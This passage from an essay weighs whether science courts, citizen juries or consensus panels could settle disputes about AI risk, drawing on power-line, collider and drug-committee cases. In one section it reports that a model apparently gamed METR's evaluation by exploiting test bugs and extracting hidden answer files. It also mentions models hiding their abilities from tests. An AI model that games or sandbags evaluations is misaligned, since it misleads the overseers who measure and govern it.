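Kantrowitz replied that a broader forum was possible, provided that a science court handled only the factual basis of each issue and stayed away from values and "competing life styles". His answer is partly reasonable, because whether Minnesota needed the line depended in part on how much electricity people would use, and experts could have argued about that forecast. But his proposal gave the farmers little reason to take part, because somebody else would still have decided whether the electricity justified using their land.

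He also blamed the governor's lack of power to make people take part. The federal energy department had been able to set the terms when it compared eleven fusion designs in spring 1977. The scientists usually defended designs they had helped to develop, and they all wanted fusion to work. Each design received three scores, including one for "reactor desirability", which is partly a matter of values, but this does not seem to have troubled anyone. But if the state had forced farmers into a hearing, they would have had one more reason to reject the findings.

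An AI court could repeat this failure. A hearing on whether a model can break into computer networks may seem peripheral to people who object that a few companies are risking everyone's lives without asking. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence asked for both scientific consensus and public support. A science court could help establish that consensus, but it could not supply the public support.

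### How hostile experts wrote a testable claim

Mazur's exchange of lists between scientists in New York was also about power lines. Mazur and colleagues show how much the wording had to change. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who warned of a hazard, initially claimed that the fields around power lines can cause biological effects in people, that such effects are likely, and that nobody can show that any likely effect is harmless.

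No study could have refuted this list, because an opponent would have had to rule out every possible effect of the fields on the body. Mazur and his co-authors illustrate the problem with apple juice. If someone claimed that drinking five gallons a year was harmful, a court could not reject the claim outright, because nobody has tested apple juice for links to every disease. The court's report might then cast doubt on apple juice even though nobody had any reason to fear it.

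In their revised list, Becker and Marino named a 765-kilovolt line of a particular design. They predicted that people exposed to the line for as little as five years would be more likely than unexposed people to differ in growth, stress, the working of the heart and nervous system, and behaviour. They gave examples of what to measure for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Researchers could now refute the claim by comparing the two groups and finding no more difference than chance would produce. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Becker and Marino had believed that one opponent thought biological effects impossible, but he told Mazur that he held no such view.

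This account is less positive than the one Mazur gave in 1993. One of the four opposing experts found even the revised list "almost impossible to judge" and suggested further changes. Two thought it specific enough to disagree with, and the fourth did not comment. The group then refused to take part in a science court. One said that a hearing might lend Marino's arguments undeserved credence, and another worried that its verdict might contradict the National Academy of Sciences. Becker and Marino became Mazur's co-authors only after the exchange had ended.

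Kantrowitz held a few hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Mazur counts these among the trials in which nobody had serious trouble separating facts from policy. At Love Canal, participants could ask whether the chemicals had made nearby residents ill without asking what anyone owed them. Mazur considers the philosophical objection a distraction. The trials support his view that the separation works in practice, but they ran like university seminars, and no one stood to lose a home or a licence because of how a question was worded.

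Many claims about AI have the faults on Becker and Marino's first list. "AI could escape human control" is irrefutable, because no number of well-behaved systems would count against it. "Our safeguards are likely to prevent misuse" has no agreed test, because nobody has said what would count as likely. Mazur and his co-authors also warn about the phrase "up to". A scientist proposed asking a court whether supersonic aircraft would reduce the ozone layer by up to 20%, and any reduction, however small, would have proved him right. A referee for AI would have to send all such claims back for rewriting.

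### Citizens in the judges' seats

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would keep the opposing experts but stop separating facts from values. In The Page 99 Test (2022), she calls Kantrowitz's court elitist and technocratic, and argues that a court should consider the facts and values of a policy issue together, before a jury of citizens. *Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes part of her reasoning. She thinks researchers' purposes shape their findings, so she wants people to scrutinise those findings when they are about to influence policy.

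Citizens would petition Pamuk's court to hear a question. According to LSE (2022), the ideal question would have a yes-or-no answer, such as "Should the government impose a national lockdown against COVID-19?" Scientists on each side would make their case and question each other. Pamuk told Undark that randomly selected jurors would bring their own political beliefs and choose one of the two positions. The jury's verdict would be advisory.

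This would have given the Minnesota farmers much more of what they wanted, because they could have asked whether the line should be built. An AI jury could consider whether a government should allow the release of models that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. The yes-or-no form is a drawback because some of the most plausible policies, such as OpenAI's restricted release of Astra, fall between the two answers.

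One objection is that ordinary people cannot weigh technical evidence. *Science Courts, People, and Prejudices*, published by the American advocacy group ACSH, asks how people without training or credentials could inspire confidence in a decision if scientists cannot. Pamuk partly concedes the point, telling Undark that better scientific literacy would be critical to such a court, although jurors would not need a doctorate.

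LSE reports that she has also answered it by citing evidence on how judges would have decided cases that went to juries. The best-known study, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), found that judges agreed with the jury in roughly three-quarters of criminal trials. But most judges are also lay people in science, so a judge and jury who agree about a disputed measurement may both have misunderstood it.

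Citizens' juries on science are closer to what Pamuk has in mind. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* describes a British jury that met in 2022 to consider editing human embryos. Its members heard experts and deliberated for four days, then wrote a detailed and nuanced report on the conditions they thought necessary. This is good evidence that lay people can say when they would accept a technology, but weaker evidence that they could tell which of two experts had misread a data set, as a science court would often have to do.

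### Three time horizons for one model

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows which parts of a technical dispute need expert judges. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

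To find the horizon, METR gives the model many software tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The evaluators ran into trouble because the model often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In June 2026 METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ only in how it scored these attempts:

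| Score for a detected cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The estimates differ so much partly because the test has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. If METR changes a few results on long tasks from failure to success, the data barely show where the model's ability runs out, and h rises sharply.

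What the model did on each task is a matter of measurement. Experts with the logs could check which files it submitted, whether they passed the tests and whether it had found the answer in a hidden file. They might disagree about borderline cases or suspect that METR had missed some cheating, and a scientist-judge would be better than a juror at resolving those questions. The confidence interval is also a matter of measurement, and even under the standard rule its upper end is eight times its lower end.

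Whether to count a cheating attempt as a failure, as a success or not at all is a convention, and the best choice depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants software written should count cheating as failure, because it needs working code. A government worried about break-ins has some reason to count it differently, since finding and exploiting a bug is the ability it fears. But counting it as success also misleads, because a model that finds the answer to a 20-hour programming task in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can do the programming. Leaving the attempts out avoids both mistakes but discards much of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

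A science court could publish all three statements as agreed facts without choosing between them, since both advocates could accept each one with its scoring rule attached. A government agency, or one of Pamuk's juries, could then decide which rule suits its purpose. Lay people could follow the argument over which rule to use without being able to read the logs.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, but it still reached some narrower conclusions. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR concluded the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. An estimate too rough to give a reliable figure may still be good enough to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold. An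 opposing advocate would want to examine the basis for these conclusions, though, because METR based its view of the model's abilities partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

Such disputes are likely to become more common. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

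### Splitting up "Is this model safe to release?"

If someone asks a court whether a new model is safe to release, the court could send the question back and ask for questions like these four instead. The numbers are only examples.

1. With its safeguards switched off, can the model take control of at least half of a named set of test networks within 24 hours, without human help?
2. With its safeguards on, can twenty skilled testers get it to do the same within two weeks?
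3. By how much would its release raise the chance of a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid in the following year?
4. Is that increase acceptable in return for the model's benefits?

A court could answer the question about ability, because someone can run the test. If the model failed, the judges could say only that it failed under the stated conditions, since it might have done better with different instructions or might have performed below its real ability. They could also ask how well the test reveals hidden skills. To measure this, researchers could train a copy of the model to conceal an ability it is known to have, then see whether the test finds it.

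Science can also answer the question about safeguards, but one result would tell us more than the other. If the testers succeed, they prove that the safeguards can fail, while a failed attempt shows only that twenty people did not find a way through in two weeks. Nobody can prove that even apple juice is harmless, so the judges should refuse if the company's advocate wants to call a failed attempt proof of safety.

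How much releasing the model would raise the chance of a major attack is close to what Weinberg called a trans-scientific question, because nobody can compare a world where the model is released with an otherwise identical one where it is withheld. A court could establish some of the facts that go into an estimate, such as how often attackers already succeed with older models, and it could report the range of estimates that experts defend under questioning. Any single figure it gave would mostly be the judges' opinion.

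It is up to governments to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with or without advice from a citizens' jury. The factual questions would still involve some value judgments. Someone has to set the threshold at half the networks in 24 hours, and a company might well prefer one that its model would not reach. The court could make that choice less important by reporting how many networks the model had taken after an hour, a day and a week. Each government could then apply its own limit to the same figures.

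## Who sits as judge

Even with a well-worded question about an AI model, a court still needs judges who can follow the evidence and have nothing to gain from the answer. Few people meet both conditions. Those who know most about a frontier technology often build it or need access to it for their research, while people with no connection to it may not understand the experts. Industry also pays for much of the world's AI research. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the governments that negotiated the UN's AI panel broadly agreed that it should be independent of the big technology companies. Yet four of the panel's forty members have their main jobs at such firms in the United States.

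Kantrowitz wanted able scientists from neighbouring fields as judges. For a dispute about whether a model can break into computer networks, the panel might be a cryptographer, a statistician and an engineer who tests aircraft software. They would be unlikely to have staked their reputations on the answer or to need a developer's goodwill for their next job. The advocates would also have to explain their evidence to scientists outside their field, which would make it harder to hide a weak argument behind jargon.

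Such judges would need more time to prepare, and they might not notice when an advocate left out an awkward result. Scientists from neighbouring fields can also have interests of their own. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that some physicists from other fields spoke against the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, before Congress cancelled it in 1993. They hoped to get the money for themselves but received none of it.

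### The collider and the black hole

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, was mainly interested in a different accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN opened near Geneva in 2008 to smash protons together at very high energies. Some people feared that it would make a microscopic black hole that would grow until it consumed the Earth. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists do research there, so few experts were unconnected to it.

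Laboratories had judged dangers of this kind before. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a committee that met in January 1978 to decide whether an accelerator at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory could create a superdense form of matter that would swallow the planet. Bernard Harvey, an associate director of the laboratory, recruited the members, sat with them and received their report. After a day and a half, the committee agreed unanimously that there was no danger. Its report was one page long, and when Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the office had no record of one.

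CERN also chose its own assessors. In 2003 it published a report by six scientists whom it described as independent, although one of them worked there. In 2007 its management set up a second group of five. At least four worked in CERN's theory division. The fifth, Igor Tkachev, is listed as a CERN physicist in the first version of the group's report and as a member of a Moscow institute in the revised one. That report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), found no basis for any conceivable threat from the collider. It relied on a long calculation by Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, and Steven Giddings of the University of California. CERN had already approved a visiting post for Giddings, which he had not yet taken up.

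Physicists reached the same conclusion about black holes throughout these years, but their reasons changed. In 1999 the panel that assessed Brookhaven's collider wrote that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make one. Two years later, theorists showed that if space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at short distances for the Large Hadron Collider to make one every second. The 2003 group accepted this but said the black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody has observed. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of that theory, wrote with a colleague that it was still an open question whether real black holes emit the radiation, though he later said that physics would have to be very weird for them not to evaporate.

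*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would happen if black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider did not decay. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider produces. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while one made by the collider's head-on beams could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano needed something dense enough to stop the fast ones, and they mainly used white dwarfs, the compact remains of dead stars.

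Giddings and Mangano's argument depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to do harm before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that are known to have lasted at least a billion years. Every distance fits at least one of these cases. They also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, so their errors should tend to exaggerate the danger.

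### Johnson's case against the assessors

Johnson asks readers to imagine a drug company that sells a product on the word of five employees. They rely on research by one of the five and by a scientist about to take a visiting post at the company. Johnson says this would be an enormous scandal and sees no reason to hold physicists to a lower standard.

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, also suspects that the assessors started from their conclusion. He quotes John Ellis, a member of CERN's second group of assessors, who told Physics World that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion". Ellis may have meant only that the evidence from cosmic rays was overwhelming, since he mentioned it in the same interview. But outsiders cannot easily tell an assessor with an overwhelming argument from one who would have found an argument whatever the facts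 were.

Johnson exaggerates when he says that CERN abandoned the argument about evaporation. Ellis and colleagues still expected any black holes to evaporate before they reached the walls of the detector. They added the survival of stars as a second argument for safety, which was a sound response to doubts about the first.

His evidence about the wording is stronger. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues, relying on that calculation, wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called their work "proof". The claims became more confident as they moved up the organisation, although the evidence was the same.

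In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga raised two objections to the calculation. Giddings and Mangano answered one within 19 days. The other was that they had assumed a minimum size for the black holes, and smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf. They had not answered this when Johnson published his article the following year. Plaga may have been wrong, but in a science court he could have questioned them about it in public, and the judges would have noticed if they avoided answering.

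### Judging the experts instead of the physics

Johnson doubts that a court could decide which physicists are right. He would have judges estimate how likely the experts are to be wrong, by asking four questions:

- Is the underlying theory new or changing quickly?
- Does the work contain many assumptions, or depend on a few observations? Giddings and Mangano relied on eight white dwarfs, and their data on five of these came from a single paper.
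- Could members of the group express doubts without harming their careers?
- Who chose the assessors, and what would they lose if they found a danger?

Johnson designed these questions for an ordinary court, which can order people to hand over documents and testify. A science court would need similar powers to find out whether anyone had kept quiet about a doubt.

In his later work, Johnson also suggests comparing what experts say about their own project with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall considered the risk of dangerous black holes negligible and was content to rely on the experts. But when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be short-sighted and have conflicts of interest, and that unlikely events deserve attention if they could do enough harm. She recognised the tension between these positions. A court for AI could do the same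 by asking a developer's safety researchers what evidence they would demand before a rival released a similar model.

Answers to such questions show how far to trust an assessment, but not whether the collider is dangerous, since people with careers at stake can still be right. Johnson thought the odds of disaster were very slim and took no position on whether to stop the collider. Judges would also need to hear the physics. At any scientific frontier the theory is new and most experts have a stake, so judges who asked only these questions would distrust almost everyone.

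### The physicists' reply

CERN's physicists replied mainly with evidence. Ellis and colleagues estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 full runs of the collider, and that those hitting stars had produced far more. This evidence is just as strong when CERN pays the people who present it.

Kapusta defends the assessors' independence. As far as he knew, the two experimentalists on Brookhaven's four-member panel had never worked in the same collaboration, and the two theorists had not published together before. He adds that physicists enjoy challenging each other's work. Johnson, relying on Posner, says that three of the four planned to do experiments at Brookhaven's collider. Kapusta also had a stake, because he had recently joined an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider.

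He gives an example of physicists correcting each other. Brookhaven's panel had argued that if collisions like those in its collider could create dangerous matter, cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Moon. Three theorists at CERN found a gap in this argument, since a dangerous particle made on the Moon might hit another nucleus and break up before it could grow. But they too concluded that Brookhaven's collider was safe, and their own laboratory was planning similar collisions, so scientists who enjoy finding each other's mistakes can still all want an experiment to go ahead.

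Kapusta accepts that outsiders have good reason to want two opposing camps. In 2000, the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero proposed a similar arrangement, in which one team would assess the danger as objectively as possible and a "red team" would try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Such an arrangement would let a court use experts with a stake as advocates without making them judges.

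Scientists outside the assessment groups, much like the judges Kantrowitz wanted, produced some of the best criticism. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, found that Brookhaven's panel had misunderstood what its own probabilities implied. The panel corrected its paper and thanked him. But when Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth in little more than five years, a specialist in gravity dismissed his argument as invalid and inconsistent. Judges from a neighbouring field would have to distinguish Kent's sound criticism from Rössler's unsound argument, which they could do more easily after hearing an opponent question both men.

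Kent also recommended that experts without a stake do this research well before anyone runs a risky experiment. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) already examines the danger from a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of CERN's. A court could hear that question now, while fewer careers depend on the answer. For AI, it could appoint judges and agree on tests before a developer trains the model in question.

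### How much financial ties change votes

Research on drug committees gives some idea of how much conflicts of interest matter. The US Food and Drug Administration asks outside experts to vote on new drugs and declare their ties to the companies concerned. In the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2006, Peter Lurie and colleagues reported on 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of these meetings at least one voter declared a conflict, but only 1% of committee members stood aside. They found a weak link between some kinds of conflict and voting, but excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the majority position at any of the 76 meetings that voted on particular drugs.

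Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed a larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board only for that company had 4.97 times the odds. If a member with no ties has a 50% chance of voting in favour, the chances for these two groups are about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ significantly from those with none.

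These studies cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may prefer to hire scientists who already like their products, but they do suggest that some ties are worse than others. In a hearing about one developer's model, a scientist who had advised several rival laboratories might be a safer choice than one who had advised only that developer. Having advised several laboratories would not help if the question were whether all frontier models need stricter containment, because rival developers could all want the same answer.

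A small court is also more vulnerable to one biased judge than a large committee is. Suppose one judge is certain to favour a developer and every other judge is equally likely to vote either way. The biased judge would decide the result in half of all cases on a panel of three, but in 23% on a panel of thirteen.

### Capture by appointment

A government that chooses the judges can shape their decisions without influencing them afterwards. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all seventeen members of the committee that advises on vaccines. He said that persistent conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in it. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised vaccines or vaccine policy. In December the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

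Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, and colleagues had meanwhile examined the old committee's record. They reported that the share of members declaring a conflict of interest had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, so Kennedy's stated reason was much weaker than it would have been in 2000. If the person who appoints judges also decides whether they have broken a rule against conflicts, that person can use the rule as a pretext for removing them.

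The energy secretary, Chris Wright, used a different method the same year. He chose five authors to review climate science, all known for doubting mainstream views on how dangerous warming is. They worked in private, and the Energy Department published their report in July 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when proposing to withdraw the legal finding behind US limits on greenhouse gases. More than 85 scientists responded with a critique of over 400 pages. The five authors had relevant expertise and would have made reasonable advocates for one side in a science court, but Wright appointed nobody to argue the other side or to judge between them.

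Federal judges in Massachusetts heard both cases, which concerned the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that a committee's membership be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. In January 2026 one judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the act, although Wright had already dissolved the group. In March another judge found that Kennedy had probably broken it too, and suspended thirteen of his appointments and the committee's votes while the case continued.

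These rulings show that a legal duty of balance can have some effect, but they came roughly six months after the climate report and nine months after the dismissals. An AI developer can release several models in that time. A judge in Massachusetts also could not impose balance on an international court, so the court would need its own rules on balance and someone independent to enforce them.

### How the UN chose its panel

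The United Nations divided the power to appoint its AI panel. Under the resolution that created the panel, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, invited applications from anyone and gave due consideration to governments' nominees. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended a list of members, and the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

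The resolution asked for experts from a range of disciplines, balanced by region and gender. It allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, and it excluded UN staff. The nationality limit keeps any one country from dominating the panel, but it also excludes many people who know frontier AI well, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. It does little to limit the industry's influence, because an American company can employ people of any nationality.

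During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in the nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Government involvement can win trust, as Pouget and colleagues argued, but some governments would use it to keep out inconvenient scientists.

Regional balance need not mean weak members, since the panel had about 65 candidates for each place. But balance is harder to achieve when the questions are narrower. Many countries have people who can judge how AI affects schools or jobs, but few have anyone who has tested a frontier model for hidden abilities. A court with three judges could not represent every region, but it could choose the three for each hearing from a large, regionally balanced pool of qualified people.

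### Remedies

If the court chose those three by lot, nobody could pick judges to suit a particular case. A lottery would not help if a government had already filled the pool with its supporters. Suppose eight of the forty people in the pool would always vote as one government wished. They would hold a majority on a random panel of three about 10% of the time. If there were twenty of them, they would hold a majority half the time.

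Limited vetoes would reduce the danger further. If each side could strike out only five names before the draw, neither could stall the case as it could under the 1976 plan. Suppose the government's opponents struck out five of its eight supporters, and the government struck out five independent judges. Three supporters would remain among thirty people, and their chance of forming a majority would fall to about 2%. This works only if the opponents know whom to strike out, so they would need to see each candidate's funding, shareholdings, past employers and public statements.

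Disclosure is a weak safeguard by itself. The drug committees' members declared their ties and usually voted anyway. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they gave even higher estimates, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough. A court should therefore use disclosures to remove judges with serious conflicts, and not rely on readers to correct for the bias.

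Fixed terms protect judges only if nobody can dismiss them early without good cause. Members of the US vaccine committee had fixed terms, but Kennedy dismissed them early. The terms should also end at different times, so that no government or Secretary-General can replace the whole pool at once. The UN panel's members all started their terms together, so they could all be replaced at once unless the General Assembly changes the schedule.

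Published dissents would help when these precautions fail. One independent judge on a packed panel could still explain where the majority had ignored evidence. Even on an honest panel, a dissent would make it harder for officials to present "no risk of any significance" as "proof". But judges may have to return to a government or employer that dislikes what they wrote. The court could let them dissent anonymously, though on a panel of three it would not be hard to guess who had.

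## Whether opposing advocates, consensus or forecasting gets nearer the truth

Honest judges with no stake in the answer can still get it wrong. How often they do depends partly on whether they hear opponents argue, negotiate a common text or write down separate estimates.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote is right. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, answer a yes-or-no question. Each has the same chance p of being right, and one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that the majority is right is

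P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k judges are right, and the sum covers every case in which those k form a majority.

If nine judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%. But if each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than any one of them alone. Nobody can assume that judges will be right more than half the time on a new question about AI, since a plausible but false argument may fool most of them.

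### When judges share their evidence

Judges in a court all hear the same evidence, so their mistakes are not independent. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. The hair could fool even an excellent jury, and adding jurors would not help.

In a simplified form of their model, the chance of a correct majority is

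P = q · M + (1 − q) · (1 − M)

where q is the chance that the evidence points to the truth and M is the chance that most judges read it correctly. The second part covers the lucky cases in which the evidence is misleading and most judges misread it.

Suppose q is 75% and each judge reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time. A single judge is then right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's case, but larger panels do worse than his formula predicts:

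| Judges | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 9 | 73% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

A court of three judges would lose almost no accuracy by sharing evidence but would gain a lot from better evidence. If a hearing exposed enough misleading material to raise q from 75% to 90%, the three judges would be right about 73% of the time, more often than nine judges who heard the original evidence.

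Dietrich and List point out that if you knew the truth and saw ten jurors get it wrong, you would expect the eleventh to get it wrong too. In the same way, forty experts who have read the same company reports, like those on the UN panel, may all agree and still add little to what a few of them would have concluded.

Judges can also make the same mistake because they share a theory. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, just before the financial crisis. They shared assumptions about the economy and had seen the same bank balance sheets, which looked safe, so they could all make the same mistake without speaking to each other. This supports Kantrowitz's preference for judges from several neighbouring fields, because a cryptographer and a statistician are less likely to have learned the same wrong idea.

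### What advocates do to the evidence

The best-known experiments on adversary hearings come from John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. In 1972, with Allan Lind, they gave some participants a series of cases that led them to expect guilt. Participants then judged a new case with balanced facts. The earlier cases biased the verdict less when two people presented opposing sides than when one person presented all the facts.

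A follow-up experiment in 1973 was less favourable to the use of opposing advocates. Law students investigated a case by buying facts about it. Those who represented a client with a weak case searched harder, so the decision-maker heard a more even set of facts than the case contained. A court for AI could have the same problem, because a determined advocate can make a poorly supported position look as well supported as the opposing one.

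In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker argued that when a dispute is about what is true, a disinterested person should control both the search for evidence and the verdict. They reserved hearings between opposing advocates for conflicts of interest, where the main aim is a fair result. Participants in their experiments tended to find these adversary hearings fairer, so using them could help a science court win acceptance even if they did not make its findings more accurate.

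Working for one side can also change an expert's estimates. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The first group tended to give higher risk scores, although both groups used the same standard instruments.

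None of these experiments put a scientific dispute before scientist-judges, who may notice a weakly supported case more easily than students do. The 1976 procedure would also make each side's concessions public, so readers could see if one side had given up most of its claims. A court could go further and require advocates to disclose every relevant result they found, including those that hurt their case. It could also appoint its own investigator, as Thibaut and Walker would have liked, and let both sides question that person.

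### What experts leave out of discussions

Panels that talk until they agree have a different weakness, which is that they can choose badly when each member has only part of the information. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. Other groups received the same information, but each member saw only some of the best candidate's good points, and only 18% of these groups chose that candidate.

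Li Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 studies of groups whose members held different pieces of information. These groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than fully informed groups, and their members talked much more about facts they all knew than about facts only some of them knew. Information about frontier AI is similarly divided. A company's engineers, a government's testers and outside researchers each know things about a model that the others don't.

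Disagreement helps bring such facts out. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported a similar experiment with 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right answer. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when none of them had started with the right preference. This supports Kantrowitz's idea better than the courtroom experiments do, because it suggests that opponents can uncover an answer neither side had proposed.

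The Delphi method avoids open discussion. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was at first 100 times the lowest, but by the end it was little more than twice the lowest. No such attack took place, so nobody found out whether the final estimates were any nearer the truth.

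Other studies used questions with known answers. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Gene Rowe and George Wright, 1999) found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Delphi groups were also usually more accurate than a simple average of estimates from people who had received no feedback.

Anonymity protects junior experts from pressure from senior ones and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. Judges could benefit from it by privately writing down their probabilities before they discuss a case. But an anonymous questionnaire cannot force an evasive expert to answer, so it would be a poor replacement for cross-examination.

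### How the climate panel reaches agreement

The IPCC has used consensus on a larger scale than anyone else. Its authors assess published research instead of doing their own. Experts review the first draft of a report, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing.

They also write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, and go through the summary line by line until no government objects to any sentence. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments accept as a whole rather than line by line.

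Governments can still remove accurate information from a summary. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, they cut several figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. But governments find it hard to disown a summary after approving every sentence in it.

In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to understate climate change. They compared projections with later observations and found that IPCC assessments had underestimated several important changes, including sea-level rise. They think scientists associate credibility with restraint and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one.

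The IPCC's 2007 report, for example, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out possible rapid changes in how ice sheets flow, because the authors thought the research could not yet support an estimate. The report said so, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. An AI panel could likewise leave the most dangerous abilities out of its estimates, since they may be the ones that experts find hardest to measure.

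But Brysse and colleagues did not take a random sample of projections, and the IPCC has also overstated climate risks. Its 1990 report projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow as usual. Temperatures rose more slowly, largely because greenhouse gases increased less than expected. The 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. It also said that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, but the correct figure is about 26%.

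The glacier error led the UN and the IPCC to request a review from the InterAcademy Council, which represented the world's science academies. In its 2010 report, the Council judged the IPCC's process successful overall. But it found that reviewers had questioned the glacier claim before publication and that the authors had not dealt with the reviewers' comments properly. It also found that the volume on climate impacts had expressed high confidence in some statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. The Council wanted the IPCC to adopt a strict conflict-of-interest policy and make sure its reports reflected genuine controversies.

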